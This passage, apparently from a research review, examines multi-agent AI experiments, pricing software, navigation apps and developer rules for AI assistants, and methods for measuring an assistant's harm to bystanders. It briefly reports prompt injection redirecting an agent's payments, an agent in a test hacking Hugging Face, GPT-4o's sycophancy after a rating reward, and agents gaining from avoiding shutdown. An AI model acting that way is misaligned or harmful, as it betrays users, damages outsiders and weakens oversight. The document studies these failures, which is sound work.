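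### A market with hundreds of agents

A tough agent in a market can take its custom elsewhere, so competition might protect people better than bargaining skill does. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Each customer wanted certain items, such as a plate of flautas, and certain amenities, such as live music. The customer's agent had to find a business that offered all of them at the lowest price. The researchers ran each condition five times and scored a purchase as

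U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. A customer who values a $10 meal at $20 gains $10 by buying it at the average price. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the same purchase loses $10.

When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still with more search results. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

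Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and they hardly ever chose the third. This gives businesses a reason to invest in answering quickly rather than lower their prices. The harm to slower businesses doesn't appear in the total, because Bansal and colleagues add up only the customers' gains.

The researchers attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives, which seems right. They generated the orders so that a proposal suited to one customer wouldn't satisfy another, so customers had little to compete over. The near-optimal results with good search also suggest that the instruction itself works in a market. An agent that sees three offers in turn, with no other agents present, would probably show the same preference for the first, though this would need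 testing.

Bansal and colleagues compared whole markets running on different models, rather than matching a strong agent with a weak one. They also tested dishonest businesses. Fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injection had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but prompt injection often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. An agent that believes what it reads may be a good assistant until someone else has a reason to deceive it.

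### A lake with five fishers

Agents that fish in the same lake can't walk away from each other as bargaining agents can, because each one's catch affects how many fish are left for the rest. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to study this. Five agents, all copies of one model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the simulation runs for twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons and collapses.

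The sustainable limit is the largest total catch x that lets the stock h recover fully:

2 × (h − x) ≥ h, so x ≤ h / 2

A full lake supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, which adds up to 120 tons each over the year. If every agent takes 12 tons instead, the lake is empty in the third month:

| Month | Stock at the start | Total catch | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
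| 2 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons.

Suppose one of five agents wants the largest possible catch for itself and knows when the simulation ends. It takes y tons more than its share once, and afterwards the five agents go back to catching half the stock between them each month. The stock stays 2y lower, so the group's monthly catch falls by y and the agent's own catch falls by y/5. The agent comes out ahead only if fewer than five months remain. An agent alone on the lake would lose the full y each month, so it would have a reason to overfish only in the final month. The same selfish objective therefore becomes more destructive as the number of agents grows, even though every agent knows exactly what it wants.

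But this can't easily explain the 2024 results. Eight of the models emptied the lake, or its equivalent in two other scenarios, in less than two months on average. At that point, each agent would have gained if all of them had taken less. An agent that expects the others to take everything has a reason to take what it can, so the collapses don't prove that the models misunderstood the problem. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6 and GPT-4 in 1.

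Piatti and colleagues found that communication between the agents reduced overuse by 21%, and that 62% of what they wrote to each other was negotiation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another intervention, in which the researchers told each agent that if everyone took more than the sustainable limit, there would be less next month. The agents survived significantly longer with this hint, although their objective was the same. This suggests that many of them had not worked out the consequences of their catch. However, the hint also gave all five agents the same number to agree on, which may have helped as much as having the calculation done for them.

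In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished for three months before a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs with full survival fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, which could easily be chance. The average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 34.8, and catches became much less equal. The newcomer served different interests from the others, but it also hadn't seen the earlier months. Testing an indifferent newcomer that had read the whole history would show which difference mattered. In at least one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

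### Newer models and new rules

Researchers still use GovSim's rules with newer models. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussion and the hint, because the hint supplies the reasoning the agents are supposed to do themselves. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a group the same model, since a more capable one might lead or exploit the others. Using one model makes sense for that study, but it leaves open whether a stronger agent would take more than its share from a lake as readily as Opus got better prices.

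*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closest to providing a single-principal baseline. It tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in a shared-resource game where some agents had the powers of a boss or a king. It also gave each model separate reasoning tasks, such as calculating how fast the resource would grow back or choosing a sustainable catch. GPT-4o and o3 did well on the tasks and survived for a long time in the game, but GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini didn't survive as long, even though they solved several of the tasks almost perfectly.

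Those three models could work out the right catch in an exercise but didn't sustain the resource in a group, so poor arithmetic isn't the whole explanation for their failure. This fits the idea that the presence of other agents is the problem. But solving a single exercise is easier than managing a resource over many rounds, so a better baseline would have one agent run the whole simulation alone.

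Making agents care about each other does not always help them survive. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of altruistic agents, selfish agents and an even mixture of the two. When they had more time to adapt, groups of smaller models often survived longer if they were selfish. Altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved. This suggests that trying to serve everyone is not enough if the agents don't know how much everyone needs. Adding a bystander's power to an assistant's objective raises the same difficulty when the bystander is poorly modelled.

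Institutions are another possible remedy. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could pass rules for their fishery, penalise excessive catches, transfer fish between agents and expel members. When fish were abundant, these powers raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of groups that survived without losing a member. The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that would have expelled a member, but voted them down.

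In the harsh version, no set of catches could keep all five alive without stored food, so someone had to lose regardless of the agents' objectives. Failure there is therefore weak evidence against those objectives. An agent that votes against its own expulsion is also doing what its principal would presumably want. Longer reasoning and a stock of food saved in advance each helped somewhat. The abundant version is more informative because everyone could survive. In that version, the agents did better when they could enforce limits on each other.

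### One assistant for several users

A company could avoid many of these conflicts by giving everybody the same agent, but the agent would then have to decide whose instructions to follow and how to divide what people need. Most assistants aren't built for this. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, notes that many are still organised around an individual user.

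*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models in three office situations but included single-principal baselines for only four models. The researchers decided in advance whose wishes should count and how much, so the tests measure whether an assistant can apply given weights, not whether it chooses fair ones.

In one situation, several employees send an assistant instructions at the same time. A chief executive might want to halt development of a new model while an engineer wants to continue. The assistant should follow the person with more authority. Models followed instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted. For example, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B.

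As a baseline, the researchers also gave the model a single user's request with everyone else's removed. Without this baseline, one would naturally blame the conflict between users for the lower accuracy. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from requests in the harmonious scenarios to requests in the conflicting ones.

| Model | Drop with several users | Drop with one user |
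|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 | −4.3 |

For the two stronger models, most or all of the drop remains when there are no other users to disagree, apparently because the requests in the conflicting scenarios were harder to carry out. For the two weaker models, most of the drop disappears, so the other users' instructions did interfere. The same poor score can therefore have different causes in different models, and the baseline is needed to distinguish them.

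Another situation is an allocation task in which the assistant has to pick one meeting time for several people. They all count equally, and the time must suit everyone whose attendance is required. In a third, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only some users may see. The researchers repeated both with a single person speaking to the assistant. For the meeting, one organiser answered for all the participants, whose calendars stayed the same. For the database, the assistant spoke either to an authorised user or to someone trying to get information they had no right to.

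| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful meetings, several people speaking | 66% | 63% | 50% | 69% |
| Successful meetings, one organiser speaking | 90% | 94% | 77% | 90% |
| Privacy score, several people speaking | 78 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Privacy score, one person speaking | 90 | 68 | 94 | 89 |
| Service to authorised users, several people speaking | 97 | 60 | 55 | 90 |
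| Service to authorised users, one person speaking | 100 | 100 | 63 | 99 |

The meeting results are for tests in which people stated their availability at the start. All four models did much better with one organiser, even though the same people had to attend and the same times suited them. The objective was the same in both cases, so it can't have caused the difference. Keeping track of several speakers is harder than talking to one, and the simulated participants may also have negotiated badly. Success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points when a weaker model played the participants.

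With the database, all four assistants served authorised users less well when other people were present. Three of them also guarded the information better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked more. GPT-5.2 answered almost every legitimate request when the authorised user was alone, but only about 60% when an attacker was also present, so one person's behaviour harmed another through a shared assistant. GPT-5.2 leaked information in about a third of conversations when it was alone with the attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also there. Testing with one person at a time would have made GPT-5.2 look more helpful and less safe than it was in a group, and would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

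Models may also give people weights that the developer did not choose. In a further test, the researchers often gave the highest authority to someone with a junior title and told the assistant that authority depends on who owns the task. Three of the four models followed the stated order about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly favoured people with senior titles regardless of its instructions. An assistant whose developer chose equal weights for the staff could therefore still serve the managers first.

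## Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody seems to have released an assistant trained to maximise its user's empowerment. The closest thing is a written aim from OpenAI. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is roughly what researchers hope empowerment measures. But a written aim isn't a training score, and OpenAI calls another value, faithfulness to what people intend, the foundation of the Spec, which requires a model to estimate people's intentions.

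Evidence from everyday use applies only by analogy, because it comes from systems that pursue a known goal for each customer and also affect other people, including other customers.

### Fuel stations that buy pricing software

A fuel station that buys pricing software gets an agent with a simple goal, the station's profit. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied fuel stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Comprehensive price data at short intervals let them observe local markets before any station used the software, after one adopted it, and after its rival did too.

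The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the pricing software, or when, so they inferred this from the prices. Software can change prices more often than a manager can, and react faster to a competitor, so they tested each station's pricing for structural breaks, which are points where data begin to follow a lasting new pattern. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method mostly detected real adoptions.

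A further difficulty is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. A manager who expects a competitor to close might buy it at the same time, and margins would then rise for a reason unrelated to the software. The study addresses this by using adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, since headquarters presumably don't buy software because of what is happening on one street.

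A station's margin is its price minus what it pays for the fuel. The 28% in the table is from the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues.

| Local market | Who adopts | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No increase |
| Two stations | One of them | No change |
| Two stations | Both | +28% |

A 28% increase in the margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station used to make 8 cents a litre, it would now make about 10.2 cents, and a driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay about €1.12 more.

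As the middle row shows, someone who tested the software at one station and watched the local market would have found no harm to drivers. The harm appeared when the second station adopted it too, although the first station's software still had the same goal. A general change in the German fuel market can't easily explain this, because it would also have raised margins in towns with one adopter.

Random errors in detecting adopters probably can't explain it either. They would put some markets with two adopters in the middle row and some with only one in the bottom row, which would make the rows look more alike. An error that affected both stations at once is more worrying. If two stations ended a price war, their pricing habits might change just when their margins rose, and the test could misclassify this as adoption. The headquarters data partly protect against that, as long as headquarters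 didn't introduce other changes along with the software.

Researchers disagree more about why margins rose than about whether they did. Economic theory makes conflicting predictions, as Assad and colleagues note. One innocent explanation is that software is better at judging what customers will pay. But a station with no local competitor should benefit from that too, and those stations' margins didn't increase. The explanation must have something to do with competition, and there are at least three candidates:

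- **Fast replies:** A station cuts its price to attract customers before its rival responds. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, there is little to gain. With only one fast station, that station can still profit by undercutting its slow neighbour.
- **Learned restraint:** Each program may have found by trial and error that price cuts lead to retaliation, and stopped making them.
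- **A shared supplier:** Competitors who buy from the same software company may end up coordinating through it, which competition lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the last of these in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article with the same main title. They are cautious about the whole question, concluding only that adoption "may have softened competition". Price data alone can't distinguish the three mechanisms, since all of them could produce the same prices. A researcher would also want to know which supplier each station used and what its program did when a rival cut its price.

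Both station owners gained, unlike the neighbours in the charging game, and the drivers, who had no agent in the market, paid for those gains. The software also had an exact specification of its owners' goal, so the harm can't have come from missing information about what they wanted. The study is good evidence that single-principal results can fail to carry over to a real market. It can't show that an assistant that widens people's options would have a similar effect, because profit is a much narrower goal.

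### The best route for each driver

A navigation app serves one driver at a time, and the driver enters the goal directly by typing it in. Suppose 1,000 people drive to work each morning. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. A short cut takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. At first nobody knows about the short cut. Then some drivers install an app that shows each of them the fastest route.

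| Drivers with the app | Time on the short cut | Time on the motorway | Average for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 500 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 900 | 28 minutes | 30 minutes | 28.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

The first 500 users lower the average travel time by five minutes, and the next 500 undo that improvement, even though the app never gives anyone bad advice. When 900 drivers are already on the short cut, the next driver saves almost two minutes by joining them but delays each of them by 1.2 seconds, which adds up to 18 minutes. The app doesn't count these delays, and each is too small for a driver to notice.

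If the drivers took turns, with half of them on the short cut each day, everyone would average 25 minutes instead of 30. A single app used by all 1,000 could arrange this. But each day, the drivers it sent along the motorway would arrive ten minutes later than those on the short cut, and the makers of a competing app would have an incentive to point this out.

The loss in this example is 20% of the best possible average. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that this loss can't exceed a third on any road network, however large, if the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with the number of cars. Real roads jam much more abruptly when they are nearly full, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

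Apps can also improve traffic for everyone, for example by directing cars away from an accident and onto roads with plenty of room. In the table, this happens up to the 500th user. We therefore can't tell from the arithmetic whether apps slow down any particular city, because that depends on how many drivers follow the advice and how full the alternative roads already are.

Researchers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from real traffic data. In the example, when 900 drivers use the app, a researcher who compared drivers with and without it would find that it saved people two minutes. Each user does save two minutes, but the average journey is more than three minutes longer than when only half the drivers had the app. Users and non-users share the roads, so the non-users' journeys don't show what would have happened without the app. A better experiment would change the advice for a whole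 city on randomly chosen days and compare the average journey time of everyone on the road.

The people who live along a shortcut are bystanders in the same sense as the manager's colleagues. In 2018 the borough of Leonia, New Jersey, closed many of its side streets to outside drivers at rush hour because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. The residents' losses were large enough for the borough to act, but the commuters might have saved more time than the residents lost, so the closures don't show that the apps made people worse off overall.

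### What an assistant owes to other people

Pricing software and navigation apps don't account for other people because their objectives measure one quantity for one customer. Developers of general-purpose assistants do mention other people, at least in their published rules.

*Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should act on its principals' behalf and give weight to their instructions. It should also give weight to the interests of non-principals. Anthropic's examples of these include a person whose words Claude is translating for a user and another AI agent that is negotiating for someone else.

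Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation "without representing their interests". It says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, but may decline to reveal things. If Claude were buying a used car for someone with a budget of $9,000, it could keep the budget private, but it couldn't claim that the budget was $7,000 or make up a cheaper car for sale elsewhere. If the seller had priced the car too low by mistake, Claude apparently wouldn't have to mention it, because it doesn't represent the seller.

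Some haggling falls between these cases. Anthropic exempts statements that both sides know aren't sincere, such as lines in a role-play. An experienced car dealer knows that people often say "that's my final offer" when it isn't, but a first-time seller may not, so whether the sentence is a lie could depend on who hears it.

For Claude's work outside negotiations, Anthropic compares it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and whether those people consented. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. For example, it would be worse for Claude to book all three meeting rooms when the manager asked for one than to book all three on her orders. This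 distinction is relevant here because nobody asked the assistants in the simulated grids to shut the bystander in or freeze them.

When these considerations conflict, ethics ranks above helpfulness to operators and users, but Anthropic describes the ranking as a matter of overall judgement and gives no weights. The constitution therefore can't settle a case like the box in the corridor, where the right move depended on the exact weight given to the bystander, and it probably isn't meant to. Harms like those the drivers cause each other are also hard to handle by judging one request at a time, because each request does almost no damage.

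OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. Its Model Spec has a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's emphasis on character and thinks the latest version widened the difference. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't let models choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

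The new Spec covers other people mainly through two of the five values. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Someone on the other side of a negotiation is affected by it, so both values seem to cover them. Under the Spec, models should also be truthful about what they know and do.

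One change in the October version may affect bystanders. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. According to Mowshowitz, it used to be a root-level rule, and a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Allowing an override makes sense if the side effects fall on the user. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder should be able to say they don't mind losing old drafts. It makes less sense if the drafts belong to a colleague, because the user is then waiving the colleague's protection.

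The change may be small in practice. Mowshowitz dislikes it, but he mentions that, according to an AI model he consulted, users could already do as much under the old rule. The Spec's firm safety boundaries still apply whatever the user says, but they are unlikely to cover ordinary losses, such as a colleague's missing draft or a meeting room that nobody else can book.

### Whether models follow the rules

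Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves, and neither company claims it is. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always act in line with the constitution's ideals, and the constitution doesn't fully fit some of the models Anthropic builds for specialised uses. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

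CNA also recalls that an autonomous OpenAI agent, during a test, seriously harmed a bystander by hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rule in the new Spec seems relevant to this kind of accident. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real. A single incident in a test doesn't show how often models harm outsiders in ordinary use, but it does show that the damage can be serious.

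Researchers can get more systematic evidence by comparing a model's answers with its developer's own rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of this kind, reports that significant gaps remain between what developers promise and what their models do. These gaps are measured across the rules as a whole, so they don't show how well models treat people who aren't in the conversation. Prices from the bargaining experiments don't show this either, since an agent can get a good price honestly or by lying.

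*SpecEval* describes a failure from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The Model Spec already discouraged this. But OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and said that changes such as this one had made the model more sycophantic. When the written rule and the training reward conflicted, the reward had more influence on the model.

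A rule about third parties could fail in the same way, perhaps more easily. Users sometimes notice flattery and give it a thumbs-down. The seller of the used car and the colleague without a meeting room can't rate the responses, so a reward based on ratings would reflect their losses only if the user happened to care about them.

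## How to check an objective for harm to other people

User ratings don't show what a colleague has lost, so developers have to measure such losses themselves. A reasonable check has seven steps:

1. List everyone who shares a space, a tool, an account or a budget with the user, and what each of them could lose.
2. Train or prompt the assistant for the user alone, and record how well the user does.
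3. Add the other people, but keep the task, the layout and the assistant's abilities the same.
4. Measure each person's options, and how often each person gets what they want.
5. Run the same situations with a reference assistant, such as one that does nothing, and compare.
6. Vary the layouts, the assistant's abilities and its objective.
7. Repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its chance events.

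When adding people in step 3, the developer should also retrain the assistant. An assistant that trained alone may harm a bystander because its training never included one. If it still harms the bystander after training with one present, the objective is the more likely cause. A language-model assistant often needs no retraining, since the developer can send it the same request twice, with and without other people's messages and calendars.

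The objectives in step 6 should include one that includes the user's goal and one that also takes the bystander into account. Without them, the developer may find harm but won't know whether it arises because the objective lacks the user's goal or because it leaves out the bystander. Disempower-Grid, the open-source simulator by Yang and colleagues, has settings for the number of walls and for switching off pulling and freezing. But its random layouts always box in the user and place the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander starts out free and can lose that freedom. A fuller check would add layouts where the bystander is also stuck and some where nobody is.

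In the hand-designed grids, Yang and colleagues averaged results over five training runs. If an objective produces a harmful assistant in one run out of ten, all five runs will look harmless 59% of the time. A developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. At about three minutes per run on one graphics card, the 29 runs take about an hour and a half.

### Estimating empowerment by simulation

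For step 4, Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by playing out many short random futures, a technique known as Monte Carlo estimation. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take one person, the current state of the grid and a horizon of three steps.
2. Pick one of the person's actions, and set up an empty table with a cell for every square of the grid.
3. Start from the current state. The person takes the chosen action, while everyone else, including the assistant, acts at random.
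4. For the other two steps, everyone acts at random, including the person.
5. Find the square where the person ends up, and add 1/N to its cell.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are N futures. The table now contains the estimated probability of each final square after that action.
7. Make a table like this for every action, and average them. The average gives the probabilities for an observer who doesn't know which action the person took.
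8. Compare each action's table with the average:

E = Σₐ (1/|A|) × Σₛ Pₐ(s) × log₂(Pₐ(s) / P(s))

Here |A| is the number of actions, Pₐ(s) is the probability of final square s after action a, and P(s) is the average of Pₐ(s) over all actions. With a horizon of one step, the estimate for the open room is 2 bits, which is correct.

### What the estimate leaves out

With a longer horizon, the algorithm no longer matches the definition. Yang and colleagues define empowerment over the person's whole sequence of actions, but the algorithm varies only the first action and treats the rest as random. Suppose someone takes three steps in a room so large that they can't reach a wall. If they choose each direction equally often, their three moves together carry 3.62 bits of information about where they end up, but the algorithm calculates only 0.62 bits.

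The algorithm's assumption that later steps are random can hide harm completely. If an assistant polishes the floor so that the person takes one normal step and then slides in random directions, the person's empowerment, as defined, falls from 3.62 bits to 0.62. The algorithm gives 0.62 bits both before and after the polishing.

The algorithm also replaces the trained assistant with a random one. It starts from a state that the trained assistant helped to create, so it can detect a box in the hallway. But it misses the harm if the assistant shuts a door whenever the bystander walks towards it. While the door is open, the algorithm counts the bystander as able to go through, because a random assistant would rarely shut it in time. The difference between the two E_B values in the exact formula for the bystander's loss was meant to capture this kind of harm, but the algorithm makes that difference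 zero because it simulates the same random assistant in both cases.

Finally, the algorithm records only the person's own position. This matters little in Disempower-Grid, where people can only walk. But in an office, a colleague could lose access to a shared folder without changing position, and the algorithm would not record the loss.

Assuming that a person moves at random gives a lower bound on their maximum empowerment. The November version of Yang and colleagues' paper incorrectly described it as a lower bound on effective empowerment. Someone who always walks north has an effective empowerment of 0, but the program would calculate 2 bits if it assumed that they moved at random.

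The result can also depend on how a programmer lists the actions. If the open room had four extra buttons that all meant "north", the one-step estimate would fall from 2 bits to 1.55, although the person could still reach the same four squares. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) similarly object in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment in general is too sensitive to how actions are encoded.

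### Too few samples

Estimates of this kind are too high on average when N is small. On the slippery floor, where the person lands in one of four cells at random, the true value is 0. If the program simulates one future per action, the four actions usually end in several cells by luck, and the formula counts the differences as control. The average estimate is then 1.32 bits. It falls to roughly 0.2 bits with ten futures per action and to about 0.016 bits with a hundred.

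Comparing two assistants doesn't cancel the error, because the error is usually larger when a person could land on more squares. If an assistant closes off part of the grid, the estimate for the bystander drops partly because the bystander has lost options and partly because the error has shrunk, so the loss looks bigger than it is. Yang and colleagues don't report which N they used, so we can't tell how much this affected their rates.

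One remedy is to raise N until the estimate stops falling. Another is to run the reference assistant twice and compare the two runs. Both runs use the same assistant, so any difference between them is noise. A developer should count a bystander as harmed only if the loss under the trained assistant is clearly larger than this difference.

### Three references, three verdicts

The choice of reference can matter more than any of these errors. Suppose a hospital robot works for a nurse, a trolley is in her way, and a patient uses the same ward. Each action has one possible result, and the robot acts once.

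| What the robot does with the trolley | Places the nurse can reach | Nurse's empowerment | Places the patient can reach | Patient's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it | 1 | 0 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pushes it against the patient's door | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |
| Pushes it into the side corridor | 4 | 2 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pushes it into the storeroom | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |

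A robot that maximises the nurse's empowerment pushes the trolley into the side corridor, which leaves the patient with 1 bit. Whether this harms the patient depends on the comparison:

| Reference | Patient's empowerment under the reference | Patient's loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the four actions at random | 0.90 bits | −0.10 bits | The robot helps the patient |
| Does nothing | 1 bit | 0 bits | The robot has no effect |
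| Takes the action with the highest total for both | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits | The robot harms the patient |

For most purposes, doing nothing seems the best baseline, because it shows whether the patient would be better off without the robot's work. A random robot is a poor baseline, since no hospital would use one. It is also useful to compare the robot's action with the best action for everyone, which shows how much the patient loses because the robot serves the nurse. But this requires somebody to decide how to weigh the two people, and by this standard almost any personal assistant harms someone. Reporting only one of the three comparisons would be misleading, so a developer should report at least those with doing nothing and with the best action for everyone.

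"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. In the grids where the assistant has a body, people can't walk through it, so an idle robot in a hallway is still an obstacle. If the developer wants to know whether to buy the robot, the right comparison is a ward without it.

### Harm by omission

If the reference does nothing, leaving a trapped bystander where they are doesn't count as harm, because the reference leaves them there too. It can count as harm if the reference acts at random. Suppose the bystander is trapped behind a box, and a random assistant has a 1 in 20 chance of moving the box away at each step. In a 50-step episode, the usual length in Disempower-Grid, the random assistant will free the bystander about 92% of the time. A trained assistant that helps its user and never touches that box will then count as disempowering the bystander.

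Whether failing to help a bystander should count as harm depends on what the assistant is for. Few people would blame a delivery robot for not rearranging a stranger's furniture, but a care robot that walks past a trapped resident has failed, even if the resident isn't its user. A check should therefore report separately how often the assistant makes a free bystander worse off and how often it fails to help a stuck one when helping would have been easy.

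### Measures of side effects

Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an AI system makes while doing a task, had to choose a comparison too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that a bad choice can create new harm once an agent trains on it. They discuss three baselines:

- The starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent that loses points for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.
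- The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.
- The state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This avoids both problems, but the comparison has to look ahead, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact.

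The disempowerment measure has a loophole like the one in the vase example, because it adds up the bystander's gains and losses in empowerment over the whole run. If a developer used it as a penalty, an assistant that had opened a door for the bystander could later reduce the bystander's empowerment by the same amount without being penalized.

Krakovna and colleagues measure the size of a side effect by relative reachability:

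d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum is over all states s, |S| is the number of states, and R is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If delay doesn't matter, R is the probability of ever getting there. Suppose a robot can stand in five places and a vase can be intact or broken, which makes ten states. Breaking the vase makes the five states with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so d = 0.5.

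Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of extra goals instead of states. Their penalty for action a in state s is

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do at extra goal i. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty for changing these values, divided by a scale. Five random extra goals were enough to discourage side effects on small grids, including one with a person pacing back and forth and one where a pallet is on its way to a person. With λ above 1, the agent never went to its target, because reaching it ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any extra goal.

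Relative reachability penalises only decreases in an agent's abilities, while AUP also penalises increases. Turner and colleagues included increases because an agent that avoids being switched off gains abilities instead of losing them.

Both side-effect measures concern what the agent can still bring about, whereas disempowerment concerns what the bystander can do, so they detect different harms. The table assumes that relative reachability ignores delays and that both measures use the latest-action baseline.

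| What the assistant does | Disempowerment | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the bystander's door and keeps the key | Detects it | Misses it | Gives a very small penalty |
| Breaks a vase far from the bystander | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Takes a master key just before a guard locks it away, but doesn't use it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Leaves a trapped bystander where they are | Depends on the reference | Misses it | Misses it |

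The locked door shows why a developer can't rely on side-effect measures to protect bystanders. The assistant can open the door at any time, so it has lost almost nothing, but the bystander can't get out. Similarly, the assistant in the first hand-designed grid could have pulled the box out of the hallway at any time.

One could adapt these penalties to measure other people's abilities instead of the assistant's, much as the losses-only version of the considerate reward does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A bystander's empowerment could in principle be one of those scores, but any flaw in the empowerment estimate would carry over to the penalty.

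### Checking language-model agents

Counting final squares doesn't work for an agent that reads and writes text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that compares strings would count them as two. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method called EELMA to handle this. A language model first turns each observation and action into a vector, so that different descriptions of the same state end up close together. EELMA then estimates effective empowerment by contrastive learning, as Myers and colleagues' method does.

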